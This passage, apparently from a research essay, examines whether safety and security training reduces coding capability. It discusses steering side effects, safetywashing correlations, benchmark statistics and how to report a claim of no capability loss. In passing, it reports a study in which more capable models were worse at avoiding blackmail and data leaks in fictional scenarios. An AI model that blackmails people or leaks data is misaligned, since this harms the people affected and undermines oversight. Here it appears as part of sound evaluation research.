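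The measured loss of capability also depends on which model is the baseline. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares finished models with copies from which researchers have removed the ability to refuse. This is practical when a company hasn't released the model from before its safety training. But if the removal also damages the copy's other abilities, the comparison will understate how much capability was lost to safety training.

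Finding no capability loss on one benchmark doesn't rule out a loss on others, as SafeCoder's opposite effects on HumanEval and CWEval showed. According to *SecPI* (2026), telling OpenAI's o3 to write secure code lowered its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of ordinary programming problems, by 6.2%. Some losses wouldn't appear on any programming test. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model trained or steered not to give in to users may also stop revising its answers when a user offers good evidence.

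*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measured eleven side effects of steering. Some methods beat a plain prompt on particular measures, but none offered a better trade-off across all eleven, and the ranking of methods changed from measure to measure. A researcher who reported only a favourable measure could therefore make almost any method appear to have no side effects.

### What a free security intervention would tell us

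If avoiding vulnerabilities is part of writing correct code, then teaching a model to use parameterised queries is capability training, like teaching it to handle empty lists, and pass@1 shouldn't fall. A steady pass@1 therefore wouldn't prove that safety training doesn't reduce capability, because the model was being trained to program better.

We can conclude little about refusal from such a result. A model that declines to write ransomware is able to write it but doesn't. A request for a working exploit from a penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own systems, may look just like a criminal's. Being better at programming won't help the model tell who is asking, so it has to turn away some honest users or help some dishonest ones. That conflict doesn't arise in `find_user`, where the secure version serves every honest user at least as well as the insecure one.

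If security is a separate skill, training a model to write secure code could reduce its capability but doesn't have to. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 programs work, 50 are secure, and the two properties are independent, so 30 programs have both. Training then raises the number of secure programs to 80, at the same rate among working and broken ones. The model still writes 60 working programs, and 48 of them are now secure.

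The open-weight models that improved in both security and correctness with SecGent had evidently not reached the limit at which any further gain in security must reduce correctness. A model with a much higher security rate might have reached it, so raising security from 54% to 77% without losing correctness doesn't show that the same is possible from 95% to 99%.

Finding no loss of capability is therefore compatible with both views. Large losses don't generalise easily either. SVEN broke many programs, but its training didn't include a test of whether they ran, so those losses are a poor guide to how much capability a model must lose when trained for refusal or honesty.

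Safety also probably isn't a single property whose effect on capability we could estimate from one example. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. Benchmarks of the same capability mostly agreed, but those labelled as tests of refusal, bias or safety detection often had correlations near or below zero with others of the same label. According to the paper, this may be because such concepts have several dimensions. If one refusal benchmark can't predict the results of another, a test of SQL queries is unlikely to predict them either.

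As models improve, they can get better at one safety aim and worse at another. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that models with more general knowledge tended to be more successful at customer service tasks (rank correlation 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (correlation −0.44).

### Perpendicular directions don't guarantee a free intervention

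Steering a model along its security direction can change how often its code works, even if that direction is nearly at right angles to its correctness direction. Suppose a toy model's internal state is two numbers, x and y, and a later layer multiplies them to get the model's chance of writing a working program. The state starts at (1, 1), so the chance is 1. Let the correctness direction be (1, 0) and the security direction be (0, 1), which have a cosine of zero. Steering along the security direction until y is 0.5 lowers the chance to 0.5, although x hasn't changed.

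*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) proves that orthogonal subspaces guarantee non-interference, but for a different case, changes to the weights of a single linear layer. If the original weights and the safety update respond to perpendicular parts of the input, neither affects what the other does with its own part. An ordinary request can still contain some of the part the update responds to, and later layers combine the results, as in the toy model. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* keeps its safety updates perpendicular to the changes that would affect general ability, but guarantees protection only to first order, which means for small enough steps.

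Experiments also show that cosines predict side effects poorly. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that the cosine between two directions explained at most 19% of the variation in how steering one behaviour affected another. One reason is that steering for behaviour A may change B a lot while steering for B hardly changes A, yet the cosine is the same in both cases. Directions with a low cosine to the model's refusal direction were no safer for refusal than others.

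Two directions for the same property can be nearly perpendicular. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), two directions each separated fake from real examples almost perfectly, but the cosine between them was only 0.11. So the low cosines between security and correctness in the steering studies can't replace functional tests. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) sensibly picks the steering strength that changes behaviour most within stated limits on capability loss, then fixes that strength before the final test.

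### How much of a safety score is capability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proposed a way to check whether a safety benchmark mostly measures general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put every benchmark on the same scale, in a matrix B. They then found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component, PC₁. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. Model i's capabilities score is

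$$c_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

The capabilities correlation is the Spearman correlation between these scores and the models' scores on the safety benchmark. It compares rankings, so it is 100% if both scores rank the models in the same order and −100% if the orders are opposite. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks was 67.5%.

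| Safety benchmark | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|
| ETHICS, recognising moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA, avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench, conversations that people would prefer | 79% |
| Resisting three kinds of jailbreak | −28% to −43% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −67% |

A company can raise its score on the top three just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting that as progress on safety. When a score correlates highly with general capability, an improvement is no evidence of any safety work beyond general progress. The improvement still has value, since a user is better off with secure code however the model learned to write it.

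A benchmark's scoring formula can create the correlation. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because its formula partly rewards accuracy. A purer measure of calibration had a 20.1% correlation. Secure-pass@1 has the same problem. Across DualGauge's ten models in Python, pass@1 has a rank correlation of 0.82 with secure-pass@1 but only 0.42 with the share of working programs that are secure. *SoK* reports that models with more security knowledge have higher secure-pass@k. That may be partly because better models have more knowledge in general.

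The choice of capability matters as well. Chen, Shuai and colleagues (2026), in *HardSecBench*, asked 18 models for hardware designs and low-level C code. They told the models what the code had to do but kept the security requirements hidden. For 14 models they also list scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software projects. These are the rank correlations calculated from their results for those 14:

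| Setting | Security and SWE-bench | Security and function on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| After help with functional errors | 0.18 | 0.71 |

By Ren and colleagues' threshold, security looks separate from capability in the middle column and much the same as capability in the right one. After the repairs, every model met at least 93% of the functional requirements, so broken code probably isn't the main reason for the high figures. Writing secure hardware code may depend on knowing hardware, which SWE-bench doesn't test.

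Fourteen models are too few to be sure of the correlation, because an observed 0.31 in a sample that size is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. Leaving Claude Haiku 4.5 out of the DualGauge comparison raises the correlation from 0.42 to 0.80. Similarly, in the audit by Wang, Han and colleagues, two safety scores seemed to trade off against each other across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

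A correlation between capability and code security across models doesn't show whether a security intervention reduces capability. More capable models may write safer code in general, even if a particular kind of security training makes each of them less capable.

### When "no significant drop" hides a drop

Many no-cost claims rest on a test that found no significant difference. If a model solves 90% of HumanEval's 164 problems before and after an intervention, and we treat the two runs as independent, chance alone gives the difference a 95% margin of

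$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{164}} \approx 0.065$$

or 6.5 percentage points. A fall from 90% to 84% would mean 60% more failures, yet it wouldn't count as significant. If the true loss were three points, a test like this would detect it only about one time in seven.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that a non-significant result is not evidence that two methods perform equally, since the test may just have been too small. The reported error bars may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found the standard errors in typical evaluations to be 40% to 60% too small, which would make the real margins 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as reported.

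Pairing helps. Both models face the same problems, so we can compare them problem by problem, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Imagine these results:

| | Solved after | Not solved after |
|---|---|---|
| Solved before | 140 | 8 |
| Not solved before | 6 | 10 |

The score falls by two problems, or 1.2 points. Only the 14 problems whose result changed contribute to the uncertainty, so the margin of error shrinks from 6.5 points to about 4.5. The data are still consistent with anything from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 3.2.

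Repeated runs make even smaller differences detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes the noise caused by a model answering the same question differently each time from the noise caused by which questions the benchmark happens to include. Averaging over many answers removes only the first kind. For two typical models that solve about half of HumanEval, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging.

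A small net change in capability can also hide many individual changes. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) studied claims that models compressed to run more cheaply are as good as the originals. In 1,707 comparisons from public records, the share of answers that switched between right and wrong was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. Accuracy didn't change at all in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. A security intervention could likewise break ten working programs and repair ten others. Rerunning the unmodified model would show how much of the switching is due to chance.

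### What a sound claim would report

Someone who claims that safety costs nothing should first state the largest loss they would still call nothing. None of the 16 equivalence claims that Singh audited did so. Let m be that margin and p the share of problems on which the two models get different results. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss larger than m when the true change is zero, a paired test needs about

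$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{m}\right)^2 p$$

problems. With a margin of two points and the 14 switches in 164 problems imagined above, that is about 1,320, eight times the size of HumanEval. Halving the margin quadruples the number.

Singh uses this formula for a stricter claim, that the score has moved by less than m in either direction, and gives the chance of success as 80%. The correct figure for this many problems is 60%, because the result has to pass two tests, one to rule out a loss of m or more and one to rule out a gain that large. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 1.4 times as many problems. A claim that safety doesn't reduce capability needs only the test for a loss, since a gain wouldn't contradict it.

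Testing more capabilities makes a claim of no capability loss more convincing but harder to establish. Suppose an intervention reduces no capability, and researchers test it on eleven independent measures, with an 80% chance of passing each. It would pass all eleven only about 9% of the time. Researchers who want to make a broad claim therefore need larger benchmarks as well as more of them.

The safety score needs the same care, or a useless model may get credit for being safe. In the audit by Wang, Han and colleagues, a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would have scored 0.690 on one benchmark, higher than five of the 21 real models. Empty programs likewise raise the security rate without being useful.

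An adequate report on code might include the following results, with invented numbers. On 2,000 tasks not used for training or choosing settings, the share of working programs that were secure rose from 60% to 80%. Pass@1 fell by 0.4 points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.4 to a gain of 0.6, within the two-point margin the researchers set beforehand. The model lost 84 tasks it used to solve and gained 76, about as many changes as between two runs of the original model. The researchers published the result for every task. They could then claim that this intervention, at this level of security, lowered pass@1 by less than two points on tasks like these, but they would need new measurements to make any claim about refusal.
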